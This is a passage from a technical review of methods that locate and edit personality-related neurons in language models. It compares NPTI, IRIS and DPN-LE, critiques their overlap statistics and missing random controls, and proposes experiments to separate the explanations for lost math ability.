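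For some target traits, the probe then classified more than 80% of the statements as the target, with little spillover (the share of statements switched to a trait that was neither the true one nor the target). Raising the target trait's neurons was enough to shift the probe's answers to the target with little spillover. Lowering only the true trait's neurons mostly produced spillover, and the target received about a quarter as many statements as the other three wrong traits combined. That is close to the third expected if the probe's answers were scattered at random over the four wrong traits.

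The effect on the model's own answers was weaker. This time the edit covered the top 30% of neurons in the whole model, about 138,000, which is more than three times as many as NPTI edits for an average trait. The model named the target trait in at most about half the cases. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality (the BFI-2's name for neuroticism), the model switched to a third trait, often extraversion, about as often as to the target. Conscientiousness and openness moved less.

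When Harada and Hamada edited only layer 16, the model almost never named the target, although an edit to the same layer had easily changed the probe's answer. This suggests that the probe's success depended on information that is also available from other layers or is unnecessary for the model's answer. The size of the edit also makes that success less surprising. Two sets of 30% can cover up to 60% of the layer, and the edit fills one of them with values typical of the target trait. A probe that reads the residual stream right after that layer is very likely to detect such a change.

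The paper describes no control with randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell how much the selection by average precision contributed. Such a control would also help explain the spillover. Harada and Hamada connect it with their finding that extraversion's neurons overlap more with those of other traits. But this model might default to the extraversion label after a large disturbance, in which case a random edit of the same size would produce it too.

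### Recognizing a trait and showing it

The neurons that Harada and Hamada found may help the model recognize which trait a statement is about without helping it express that trait. Half of the BFI-2's statements for each trait describe the low end, so both "talkative" and "quiet" belong to extraversion. A neuron with a perfect score for extraversion has to respond to both, which makes it a neuron for the subject of sociability. NPTI instead selects neurons that behave differently in a talkative person's answers than in a quiet person's. The two methods could therefore select quite different neurons for extraversion.

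Harada and Hamada also distinguish recognizing a trait from writing in character. Their probes could read the trait well about a fifth of the way through the model's layers, while earlier studies of personas found the clearest separation in later layers. They attribute the difference to the task, because recognition may need less processing. Their interventions show a partial causal effect on naming a trait, but they didn't test the edited model on PersonalityBench, so the effect on its expressed personality is unknown.

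### One trait in different situations

IRIS applies NPTI's selection rule separately to each of its 30 topics, so Wei and colleagues could test whether a trait's neurons stay the same across situations. If a neuron contributes to agreeableness in general, the rule should select it whether the question is about money, travel or philosophy.

They represented each topic as a list with one entry per neuron. The entry is the neuron's activation probability if the neuron passed the rule for that topic, and zero otherwise. They compared these lists using PCA. In both LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the two most distant topics within a trait were about as far apart as two different traits. Related topics tended to lie close together, so the differences are probably not just noise.

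This suggests that many of the neurons NPTI selects respond to a trait only in certain kinds of conversation. Wei and colleagues compare this finding with the psychological theory that people's behavior depends on the situation as well as their personality. A simpler explanation is that an agreeable person uses different words when discussing fashion than when discussing politics, and the selection rule picks up those words.

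But the comparison probably exaggerates the differences, for two reasons. Thirty topics make 435 pairs, and the finding concerns the most distant of them, not a typical pair. The zeros also make similar neurons look different. For example, a neuron might be active at 60% of tokens in two topics, with a δ of 0.101 in one and 0.099 in the other. Its behavior is almost identical in both, but its entry is 0.60 for the first topic and zero for the second. A more direct test would report the chance-corrected overlap between the topics' neuron sets and count the neurons that are in the high set for one topic and the low set for another.

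Wei and colleagues also checked whether different questions on the same topic produce similar activity. They tested four topics with 1,200 questions each and found that the questions clustered by topic. They made the plot with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups labelled in advance. Because the method itself produces some of the separation, these clusters are weaker evidence than clusters found without the topic labels.

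### How IRIS uses the topics

Write eₜ for the weight that IRIS gives topic t. To push the model high on a trait, IRIS adds this amount to a neuron:

addition = γ · a₉₅ · Σ eₜ f(δₜ)

The sum covers only the topics in which the neuron is in the high set. A neuron that is in the high set for every topic can get the full NPTI addition, while one that is in it for a few topics gets a large share only if those topics have most of the weight.

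The weights are probably close to equal, because the softmax turns small differences in similarity into small differences in weight. If the similarities lie between 0.2 and 0.4, for example, every weight is between 0.030 and 0.037, close to the 0.033 that each of the 30 topics would get with equal weights. If the invented extraversion neuron to which NPTI adds 0.41 passes in 12 of the 30 topics, with the same δ each time, then with equal weights IRIS adds 12/30 of 0.41, or about 0.16.

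IRIS may therefore work mainly by favoring neurons that respond to the trait in many situations, rather than by finding the right neurons for the current one. Setting every weight to 1/30 would test this. If the trait scores stayed the same, IRIS's effectiveness would not depend on matching the situation.

Wei and colleagues checked the matching by comparing IRIS's choices with those of a separate classifier they trained to identify topics, and the results were mixed. On PersonalityBench questions about agreeableness, IRIS's two highest-weighted topics agreed with the classifier in 6.1% of cases and its five highest in 17.2%, close to the 6.7% and 16.7% or so expected from picking topics at random. For the other four traits, the agreement for two topics was between 13.3% and 20.6%, which is better than chance but low for a method that depends on recognizing the situation.

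IRIS's lead over NPTI in the average trait total, 9.59 to 9.43, comes almost entirely from openness:

| Trait | NPTI | IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.09 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.90 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.36 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.94 |

The NPTI column matches Deng and colleagues' results to the last digit, so Wei and colleagues probably copied it. Wei and colleagues write that both methods used a γ of 1.4, but the original openness edit probably used 0.9 or less, so at least part of IRIS's advantage on openness may come from a stronger edit.

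SPBench, a second test set that Wei and colleagues built, gives a better comparison because there were no published NPTI scores on it to copy. It has 90 questions per trait, three for each topic, and IRIS and NPTI both used a γ of 1.1. IRIS scored higher on all five traits, but its average was only 9.26, compared with 9.09 for NPTI. Five psychology students who ranked answers to PersonalityBench questions also preferred IRIS, giving it an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.42 for the P² prompt and 2.62 for NPTI. IRIS therefore probably does improve on NPTI, but only slightly.

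Wei and colleagues also varied the topic weight above which IRIS clips opposing neurons, trying thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 while pushing agreeableness high. If the topic weights are all near 0.033, a threshold of 0.01 clips the opposing neurons of every topic, while 0.10 and 0.20 clip almost none. Fluency improved as the threshold rose and was stable between 0.10 and 0.20, as expected if those two settings do nearly the same thing. The trait score rose and then fell.

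Some neurons that oppose agreeableness may therefore also help the model write fluently, in which case their effects would not be specific to agreeableness. But clipping fewer neurons also makes the whole edit smaller, and the test covers only one direction of one trait.

### Neurons that several tasks share

Work on tasks other than personality provides clearer causal tests. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for MLP neurons that help or hinder a model on four multiple-choice tasks: naming the type of an entity (such as a person or a place), splitting a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment, and answering commonsense questions.

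Their method, NeuronLLM, estimates how much the probability of the correct option changes as a neuron's value rises from zero to its actual level. It repeats this with the options in three different orders to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. For each task, it labels the 100 neurons with the most positive effect "good" and the 100 with the most negative effect "bad". Li and colleagues set good neurons to zero and doubled the values of bad ones to harm performance, and did the reverse to improve it.

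Many neurons were selected for more than one task. The table shows how much accuracy LLaMA 2-7B lost, relative to its original score, after edits to 100 neurons selected for the task or to 100 of these shared neurons.

| Task | Neurons selected for the task | Common neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Entity types | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Splitting into phrases | 35.2% | 32.0% |
| Sentiment | 66.9% | 47.3% |
| Commonsense | 50.3% | 32.0% |
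| Average | 51.4% | 38.5% |

Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selection clearly matters. Yet changing the common neurons caused about three quarters as much damage on average as changing neurons chosen for the task. Someone who tested only sentiment could have mistaken the common neurons for sentiment neurons. The four tasks also share a format, so these neurons may help the model choose a letter from A to D rather than support a deeper ability that all four tasks need.

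After removing the common neurons, Li and colleagues found that the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. However, some still had effects elsewhere. In one experiment on LLaMA 2-7B, they used larger groups of task-specific neurons, 1,200 for sentiment and 500 for commonsense, to improve each task. The percentages they report correspond to these changes out of 300 questions:

| Neurons changed to improve | Sentiment questions | Commonsense questions |
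|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +18 | −20 |
| Commonsense | −31 | +18 |

The 300 questions are three versions of only 100, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But this tests causal specificity directly, and neurons that had passed a filter for task specificity failed. Of these results, it is also the closest to personality editing, because sentiment has something in common with traits such as neuroticism, and the commonsense questions come from CommonsenseQA, where NPTI's high-neuroticism edit caused its largest loss in Deng and colleagues' tests. Nobody has shown that the same kind of neurons caused both losses.

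### When the overlap measure is unclear

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to run language models on small devices, shows why the chance values matter. To load only a model's most important neurons, the group gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts for question answering, summarization and translation, and selected the 40% of neurons in each layer with the largest absolute activations.

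Kabakibo and colleagues first report a neuron overlap of 68% to 72% between any two tasks, and about 60% among all three. They take this as evidence of a core of neurons that the model always uses. They then look for task-specific neurons, again selecting the top 40% for each task, and report an overlap of only 24% to 26% between tasks. Within a single task, the neurons for different groups of ten prompts overlap by 58.6% to 69.5%.

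The two figures for different tasks can't both be right if they describe the same sets and use the same measure, which the paper doesn't define. If the lower figure is a Jaccard overlap, it is almost exactly the 25% that two random sets would give. If it is a shared fraction, it is well below the 40% expected by chance, so a neuron important for one task would be less likely than a random neuron to be important for another. Either result would be odd in a model with a large common core.

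The higher figure is above chance by either measure, which supports a common core. The evidence for task-specific neurons is much weaker. If the overlap between tasks is really 68% to 72%, two different tasks overlap at least as much as two groups of prompts from the same task, although groups of only ten prompts give noisier sets of neurons. The comparison also measures only how active neurons are, which can reveal selectivity, but a very active neuron may have little effect on the answer.

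A small overlap does not prove separation, either. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark that combines math and commonsense steps, reports an overlap of only 3% between the neurons for the two kinds of step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 9% in a smaller model. But if each set had 1,000 of the larger model's 458,752 neurons, two random sets would share about 0.2%. The math and commonsense sets would be mostly different, but their overlap would be roughly 14 times what chance would give.

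Overlap also depends on the layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for different subjects of study. In layer 5, nearly all subjects share many of these neurons. In layers 15 and 25, related subjects still overlap but dissimilar ones overlap much less, and in layer 35 the overlap rises again. A personality edit in the middle layers might therefore interfere with other abilities less than one in the early or late layers, but this is a guess, because the analysis didn't include personality.

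### The missing comparison

We found no study that directly compares personality neurons with reasoning neurons, nor one for neurons that handle emotion, style or safety, although one may exist. Such a study would have to avoid the problems above.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* offers a suitable design. It compares neurons for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task has pairs of prompts that lead to different continuations. The researchers score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by an estimate of how strongly it affects the model's preference between the continuations. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation changes and the change matters for the answer. The researchers then measure how much the top-scoring neurons overlap between each pair of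 tasks.

An experimenter could add the five personality traits to such a list, along with emotional wording, formal style and refusal of harmful requests. The experiment would have three steps:

1. **Select the neurons.** Use the same scoring method for every trait and task, and repeat the selection on two separate halves of the data. The overlap between the halves shows how much agreement to expect when nothing but the prompts has changed.
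2. **Compare the sets.** Calculate the chance-corrected overlap separately for each layer.
3. **Edit the neurons.** Divide a trait's neurons into those it shares with other tasks and those it doesn't. Change equal numbers from each group by the same total amount, do the same with random neurons from the same layers, and measure both the trait total and the scores on the other tasks.

The second step matters especially for sets chosen by sensitivity alone, because they are so large. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 40.5% of the neurons in LLaMA's layer 12 were sensitive to openness. If 40% of that layer's math neurons were also sensitive to openness, that would be about the overlap expected by chance, and not evidence of a serious conflict between openness and math.

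The third step would test causal specificity. If a trait has neurons of its own, editing the unshared neurons should change the trait's total score and leave math scores almost unchanged. If only editing the shared neurons changes the trait, choosing among them more carefully would not be enough to avoid the loss of ability.

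## Whether a fall in scores shows that the neurons have other functions

Zheng and colleagues found that NPTI lowers math scores and concluded that the edited neurons are "multifunctional", meaning that they serve general knowledge as well as personality. The lower scores show that the edit interferes with math, but they don't show that the neurons have other functions when unedited. Editing the neurons could disrupt math even if they normally play no part in it.

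They reason the same way about DPN-LE, which reduces math ability most when it lowers extraversion or raises neuroticism. They suggest that these traits "may share neural substrates with reasoning capabilities", but they didn't measure which neurons the model uses for reasoning.

### Three ways an edit could lower a math score

Zheng and colleagues favor the explanation that personality and other abilities share neurons. If the model uses some of the edited neurons for arithmetic, changing them damages its arithmetic directly. An edit that changes many of the neurons a task needs should then lower performance on that task more than an equally large edit that leaves those neurons unchanged.

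An average NPTI edit changes 9.5% of the model's neurons, so by chance alone it would change about 9.5% of those needed for arithmetic.

Scores may instead fall because the edit sends later layers values they rarely receive. Suppose a neuron in a later layer helps with carrying digits, and its gate input is normally −0.5 but rises to 2 when there is a digit to carry. If the edit raises this input by 1, the neuron stays on even when there is nothing to carry, although the edit did not target it. If this explains the fall in scores, changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amount should do similar harm.

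The model may also score lower because it is expressing the trait that the edit produced. An anxious person second-guesses a correct answer, and a careless person skips a step. If such behavior causes the loss, a prompt that produces the trait just as strongly should lower scores as much as the edit does.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same edit.

### What the published losses suggest

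The NPTI losses follow the number of edited neurons closely. The table gives the total number of edited neurons for each trait and the loss on GSM8K, in points, averaged over the two directions.

| Trait | Neurons edited | Loss found by Zheng and colleagues | Loss found by Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59,983 | 41.81 | 2.45 |
| Extraversion | 51,946 | 37.42 | 2.30 |
| Agreeableness | 42,091 | 24.15 | 2.15 |
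| Neuroticism | 35,524 | 21.35 | 1.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 27,275 | 17.25 | 0.80 |

The traits rank in the same order in all three columns. The correlation between the number of neurons and the loss is 0.98 for the larger losses and 0.93 for the smaller ones. But there are only five traits, and the two experiments probably edited mostly the same neurons, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

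Shared neurons and unusual values would both produce this pattern, because a larger edit changes more of the neurons that arithmetic needs and also disturbs the network more. If the model made mistakes because it was acting in character, there would be no obvious reason for them to depend on how many neurons were edited. Other factors matter too, since DPN-LE's math losses vary widely even though it edits almost the same number of neurons for every trait.

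The number of neurons changed also can't explain why the two directions of a trait lower scores by different amounts. Pushing agreeableness high and pushing it low change the same 42,091 neurons, and the high and low sets are almost equal in size. Yet Zheng and colleagues measured a loss of 15.09 points for the high direction and 33.21 for the low one. Acting in character could explain the difference if a disagreeable character makes less effort to answer a stranger's math questions.

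Shared neurons could also explain the fall in scores. If the unedited model is agreeable by default, the neurons in its high set are probably active much of the time, so clipping them would remove more of the model's normal activity than clipping the low set. An experimenter could check this by measuring the total activity that clipping removes in each direction while the model solves math problems.

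### Mistakes in character

The main evidence that the edited models were acting in character comes from reading their answers. Deng and colleagues based their explanation on the anxious tone they noticed under high neuroticism and the fuller reasoning under high conscientiousness. They don't report how often either pattern appeared, or whether the anxious answers were wrong more often than calmer ones from the same model. A model pushed high on neuroticism will sound anxious whatever causes its errors, so the tone alone is weak evidence.

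Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation for the few scores that rose under IRIS. They suggest that some edits lead to longer explanations, and so to more reasoning, while others help the model understand the everyday situations in the questions. But none of the gains is larger than 1.0 point, which is within sampling error, so they may be due to chance.

Refusals, such as those of the IRIS model under low openness, are a clearer case because a scoring program marks them wrong even if the model could have solved the problem.

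If refusals caused the entire math loss under low openness, the IRIS model would be refusing about 12% of the problems it could otherwise solve, and the NPTI model that Zheng and colleagues tested would be refusing about 88%. A rate of 12% is believable, but 88% is hard to attribute to the character. People low in openness are practical and fond of routine, and neither quality would stop them from doing everyday arithmetic. Counting the refusals among the saved answers would show how much of the loss they caused.

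If the character causes the mistakes, two edits that produce a trait equally strongly should lower scores by about the same amount. The results for NPTI and IRIS do not fit this well. Their trait totals for neuroticism are 9.92 and 9.94, so the judge gave both models an average of at least 4.9 out of 5 for high neuroticism. But the CommonsenseQA score fell by 7.0 points under NPTI and rose by 1.0 under IRIS. For conscientiousness, the trait totals are 9.25 and 9.09, and low conscientiousness lowered the GSM8K score by 1.9 points under NPTI and 8.4 under IRIS.

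How anxious or careless a model sounds therefore doesn't determine how much ability it loses. However, the judge scored the traits on questions about feelings and choices, and the two models may not have shown the traits equally strongly during the benchmarks.

Users sometimes want mistakes that fit the personality. Someone simulating a careless bookkeeper for a training exercise may want the errors, but someone who wants a cheerful tutor does not. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that the right balance between personality and task completion depends on the use.

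### Reasoning after training on a trait

Fine-tuning can give a model a trait without anyone choosing which neurons to change. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to have high or low levels of each Big Five trait and then tested their reasoning.

To make the training data, five text generators based on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one per Big Five trait, were trained on about 846,000 Facebook posts by people with Big Five scores. As another model wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios, the generators shifted its choice of words toward the high or low end of a trait. Each scenario has ten replies, one for each end of each trait, which makes 100,000 short dialogues. A classifier identified the intended level in 80.4% of the posts that the generators wrote, compared with 50% for guessing, so the generators express the traits noticeably but not perfectly.

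Li and colleagues gave the models trained on these dialogues eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and the broad knowledge test MMLU. Models with high conscientiousness or high agreeableness consistently reasoned better, and models with low extraversion or low neuroticism generally did too. The paper compares this with studies in which the same traits correlate with people's performance on reasoning tests.

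The table shows which direction of each trait did better in their overall results, and which did better on GSM8K after the neuron edits.

| Trait | Fine-tuning | NPTI (Deng and colleagues) | NPTI (Zheng and colleagues) | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | high | high | high | high |
| Agreeableness | high | high | high | low |
| Extraversion | low | high | high | low |
| Neuroticism | low | low | low | low |

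The neuron edits agree with fine-tuning in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance. This is modest support for the explanation that the model is acting in character, especially as the two NPTI columns are not independent. The two methods agree in every case for conscientiousness and neuroticism, the traits that could most obviously affect careful work.

The results for extraversion don't fit this explanation well. Models fine-tuned to be introverted generally reason better than those fine-tuned to be extraverted, but in Zheng and colleagues' results for NPTI, inducing low extraversion lowered math scores by about four times as many points as inducing high extraversion. If introversion itself made a model worse at math, the models fine-tuned to be introverted should have done worse too. The two kinds of introversion may differ, since PersonalityBench uses descriptions written by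 ChatGPT and *BIG5-CHAT* uses real people's posts. A model playing a character who says as little as possible might be more likely to leave out its working than one playing a character who is only quiet in company.

Low openness raises a similar question. It damages math performance more than any other direction in all three neuron-editing experiments, but Li and colleagues do not identify a better direction for openness when they summarize their results.

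The differences after fine-tuning may also come from the quality of the training text rather than from character. People who score high on conscientiousness may write more carefully and with fewer spelling mistakes, and a model trained on such text could reason better without acting like a conscientious person. Training on posts of equal quality from high and low scorers would help separate the effects of writing quality and character.

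### Traits that come from a prompt

A prompt doesn't directly change any neurons, so a prompted model is the natural comparison for an edited one. If acting in character causes the fall in scores, prompting should lower them by as much as editing does. Li and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that personality prompts can make a model's reasoning too narrow. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues that found persona prompts affect how models reason about other people's beliefs. These findings make it plausible that a persona alone can change task performance, but they don't show how much of NPTI's loss comes from acting in character.

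Deng and colleagues ran the capability benchmarks only on the unedited and neuron-edited models. The P² prompt and NPTI have almost the same trait totals for agreeableness and conscientiousness, so they could also have run the benchmarks on the unedited model with the P² descriptions in the prompt. This would have shown whether a model prompted to play a disagreeable or careless character makes as many mistakes as the edited model.

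### Pushing many neurons at once

NPTI can raise a neuron well beyond its usual values, but a combination of values can be unusual even if each one is ordinary. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an edit raises each of them by 1. No single value would stand out. But the sum of the values normally has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, and the edit raises it by 1,000. That is about 32 standard deviations, so later layers will almost never have received such a combination during training.

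Real neurons don't vary independently. Personality neurons probably rise and fall together when the model plays a character, so raising them together is less unusual than this calculation suggests. It may even be less unusual than raising the same number of random neurons, in which case a random control would do more harm than the edit it is meant to match.

One of the DPN-LE experiments shows what happens when an edit is too strong. Zheng and colleagues increased γ, which has a different scale in DPN-LE than in NPTI, while editing the same neurons. These are the totals for extraversion:

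| γ | Trait total | Fluency total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.99 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.39 | 9.20 |
| 1.2 | 8.07 | 7.61 |
| 1.5 | 6.20 | 2.67 |

At a γ of 1.5, the fluency total is near its minimum of 2, and the text is close to unreadable. The trait total has also fallen almost to 6, the value for an unedited model. The neurons have the same normal functions at 0.8 as at 1.5, and only the size of the edit differs. Someone who tested the model's math only at 1.5 would probably find almost no ability left, and could wrongly conclude that extraversion and arithmetic depend on the same neurons. The γ at which the text breaks down varies by trait, since agreeableness still has a fluency total of 8.74 at 1.5.

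Researchers usually test how much the choice of neurons matters by editing random ones as a control. Changing random neurons had little effect in the NeuronLLM and language-neuron experiments, but an average NPTI edit changes more than 400 times as many neurons as the NeuronLLM control. The kind of edit also differs, because switching a neuron off sets it to zero, a value that later layers commonly receive, whereas NPTI can double an already high value. So neither result shows that a random edit on the scale of NPTI would be harmless.

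Zheng and colleagues did not run a control with randomly chosen neurons. Deng and colleagues' ablations vary the number of neurons, the strength of the edit and the layers, but they always use neurons that NPTI selected.

"Moved equally far" can also mean two different things in such a control. Suppose an edit moves the residual stream by 0.1 along each of 1,000 neurons' output directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the total movement is 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2. If the cosine between any two directions is 0.05 on average, the total is

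0.1 × √(1,000 × (1 + 999 × 0.05)) = 22.6

which is seven times as far. Neurons that serve the same trait may well have slightly similar output directions, while random neurons have less reason to. A control that matches only the change to each neuron could therefore disturb later layers much less than the real edit, and its small effect would make the shared-neuron explanation look stronger than it is. A second control should match the total movement of the residual stream.

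### Where a behavior is represented and where to edit it

NPTI and DPN-LE are both based on the assumption that an editor should find where a model represents a trait and edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and located each fact with a method called Causal Tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then copy the output of a few neighboring MLP layers from the run without noise into the noisy one. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

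The next experiment used ROME to rewrite one MLP layer at a time so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If editing works better where the fact is stored, the rewrite should work best in the layers where tracing had the largest effect. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

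The last comparison probably makes tracing look less useful than it is. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues partly address this concern by finding the same result with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit restores the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing helped predict success on that task, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

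One likely reason is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another contributes. An edit can then succeed in a layer far from where the model stores the fact.

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found the right neurons. Dai and colleagues did this when they strengthened or suppressed their knowledge neurons to see whether the model's recall of the fact changed accordingly. Hase and colleagues point out that such a check doesn't show whether edits work better where localization is stronger, whether the edited components are necessary, or whether they are the best ones to edit.

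The personality results have the same gaps. NPTI selects the most neurons in late layers, but editing the middle layers changes the trait score most. Changing a trait also doesn't require editing all of the selected neurons. On openness, ActAdd gets a trait total of 8.52 by adding a vector to the residual stream at a single layer, while NPTI gets 8.50 by editing about 60,000 neurons throughout the model.

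Inferring from a lower math score that the edited neurons do arithmetic has a similar weakness, because it uses the effect of an edit to decide what the edited part normally does. Hase and colleagues showed that an edit's effect can be a poor guide to where a model stores information. However, they studied deliberate changes to single facts, not the side effects of changing thousands of activations, so their results don't directly refute the inference about arithmetic.

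### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The experiment should start from a case where NPTI clearly does harm, such as the 60-point loss Zheng and colleagues found under low extraversion. With a loss of 3 or 4 points, sampling error would hide any difference between the explanations. The experimenter would compare the edited model with three other conditions on the same GSM8K questions. The table shows the loss each explanation predicts, relative to the loss from the NPTI edit.

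| Condition | Shared neurons | Unusual values | Acting in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons, moved equally far | smaller | similar | little or none |
| Prompted model with the same trait score | little or none | little or none | similar |
| Edit switched off for the math questions | none | none | part of it remains |

For the random condition, the experimenter would draw as many neurons from each layer as NPTI edits, excluding those NPTI selected, and add and clip by the same amounts. Repeating this with twenty draws would show how much the result depends on which neurons are drawn. A second version would match the total change that NPTI makes to the residual stream, for the reason given above.

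The prompted model has to match the edited one on low extraversion, not just on the trait total. The judge should also score the math answers for extraversion, since a model can be reserved when discussing a party but not when solving an equation. Prompting the model with a description of similar length that is unrelated to personality would show how much the extra text alone lowers the math score.

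In the last condition, the edited model answers several personal questions in character. The experimenter then switches the edit off and asks the math questions in the same conversation. The unedited model has to process the earlier answers again, because otherwise its attention blocks would use values computed during the edit. Only the text can then keep the model in character, so any remaining loss in math scores must come from that text. If the model still sounds reserved but its math scores recover, acting in character is probably not the main cause of the fall in scores.

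The fall in scores may well have several causes. Suppose the NPTI edit lowers the score by 60 points, editing random sets of neurons lowers it by 25 on average, and the matching prompt lowers it by 10. If the effects simply add up, 25 points are left over, and only these would suggest that the extraversion neurons matter more for arithmetic than neurons picked at random. The 25 points from the random sets could include some damage to arithmetic neurons hit by chance.

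## Whether editing fewer neurons keeps ability intact: DPN-LE

If NPTI harms math because it changes shared neurons or produces unusual values, editing fewer neurons should do less harm. DPN-LE changes about 1,400 neurons per trait, roughly a thirtieth of NPTI's number. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it preserves general ability substantially better. Their results support this for math but not for factual recall, and most of their ability tests used a weaker edit than the one that produced their best personality scores.

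### Choosing about 1,400 neurons

For each trait, Zheng and colleagues pair each of the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions with a randomly chosen high description and, separately, a randomly chosen low one, which makes 2,000 prompts. The model only reads these prompts, whereas in NPTI's search it also generates answers.

At the last token of each prompt, DPN-LE records the full product of every neuron in layers 12 to 31, where the plots show the two groups of prompts separating. It then calculates a difference for each neuron:

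s = mean under high prompts − mean under low prompts

A neuron has to pass two tests. Its effect size d, which is s divided by the spread of the neuron's values, must be above 0.8 or below −0.8. The absolute value of its s must also be in the top 0.5%, which is about 72 neurons in a layer of 14,336. The table applies both tests to four invented neurons in a layer where the cutoff for the absolute value of s is 0.35.

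| Neuron | High mean | Low mean | Spread | s | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 | high set |
| B | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −1.25 | low set |
| C | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | rejected, s too small |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | rejected, d too small |

Neuron C distinguishes the two personas most reliably, but DPN-LE excludes it because its values are small. Small values can still matter if the neuron's output direction wᵢ is long, but the selection does not account for that length.

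The effect-size test excludes few neurons for any of the five traits. Without it, DPN-LE would select about 1,434 neurons from the 20 layers, and the actual counts range from 1,407 for agreeableness to 1,433 for extraversion. DPN-LE therefore comes close to simply selecting the neurons whose averages move furthest.

The average of 1,424 neurons per trait is 0.5% of the neurons in the edited layers and 0.3% of those in the whole model.

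### Changing them

To push a trait high, DPN-LE adds γs to each selected neuron in both sets. To push it low, it subtracts γs.

With γ at 0.8, a push toward the high end adds 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 to neuron A at every token, so a value of 0.05 becomes 0.37. A push toward the low end subtracts 0.32, so the same value becomes −0.27. Neuron B has a negative s, so a push toward the high end lowers it by 0.40. The edit doesn't clip any values, and a γ of zero leaves the model unchanged.

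A γ of 1 moves a neuron by the whole distance between its two averages. If neuron A is normally halfway between them, at 0.10, then a γ of 0.5 takes it to its high average of 0.30, and a γ of 1 takes it to 0.50.

The weighted variant, DPN-LE_w, multiplies each addition by a weight between 0.75 and 1 and gives the highest weights to the neurons with the largest effect sizes. If neuron A ranks in the middle, its weight is about 0.875 and its addition falls from 0.32 to 0.28.

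Because DPN-LE edits the full product, each neuron moves the residual stream by a fixed amount along its own direction. The selected neurons in a layer together add

γ(s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s₇₂w₇₂)

This sum is the same for every token, so adding it to the residual stream as a fixed vector at each layer would give the same answers without changing any neuron. DPN-LE is therefore a form of activation steering, like ActAdd, with a vector built from 72 neurons per layer. The low edit is exactly the high edit with its sign reversed.

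### Personality scores

Zheng and colleagues reran the two prompting methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and copied NPTI's scores from the original paper.

| Method | Trait total | Fluency total |
|---|---|---|
| One adjective | 8.69 | 9.83 |
| P² | 9.35 | 9.90 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| DPN-LE | 9.11 | 9.08 |
| DPN-LE_w | 9.10 | 9.03 |

DPN-LE covers 78% of the distance from 6 to 10. It does best on neuroticism (9.93) and worst on openness (8.58). When asked about a conflict between colleagues, the model edited for low agreeableness opens with "Ugh, really?" and dismisses the matter as drama, while the one edited for high agreeableness suggests mediation.

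The paper calls DPN-LE's fluency scores high, but they are clearly below those of NPTI and both prompts. P² beats DPN-LE on both totals without any editing.

The 9.11 also comes from choosing the best γ, between 0.8 and 1.5, separately for each trait and direction. With γ fixed at 1.0, the trait total is 8.59. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of questions for choosing γ. If the same 90 or so test questions per trait were used for both tuning and scoring, the 9.11 is somewhat inflated.

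On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zheng and colleagues used a γ of 1.0 throughout and got an average trait total of 8.89, compared with 8.44 for the one-adjective prompt and 8.19 for P². They call this the best overall result, but their comparison leaves out NPTI. Deng and colleagues had already reported 9.47 for NPTI on that model, and NPTI scored higher than DPN-LE on all five traits. The two groups' averages for the prompts differ by only about 0.1, so comparing across the papers is reasonable. Zheng and colleagues report no fluency or ability scores for DPN-LE on Qwen.

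DPN-LE matched the questionnaire answers of 300 real people much less closely than NPTI did. Its errors across the five traits total 6.75, compared with 6.64 for the weighted variant and 3.50 for NPTI. Even a prompt with examples has a lower total error than DPN-LE, at 5.96.

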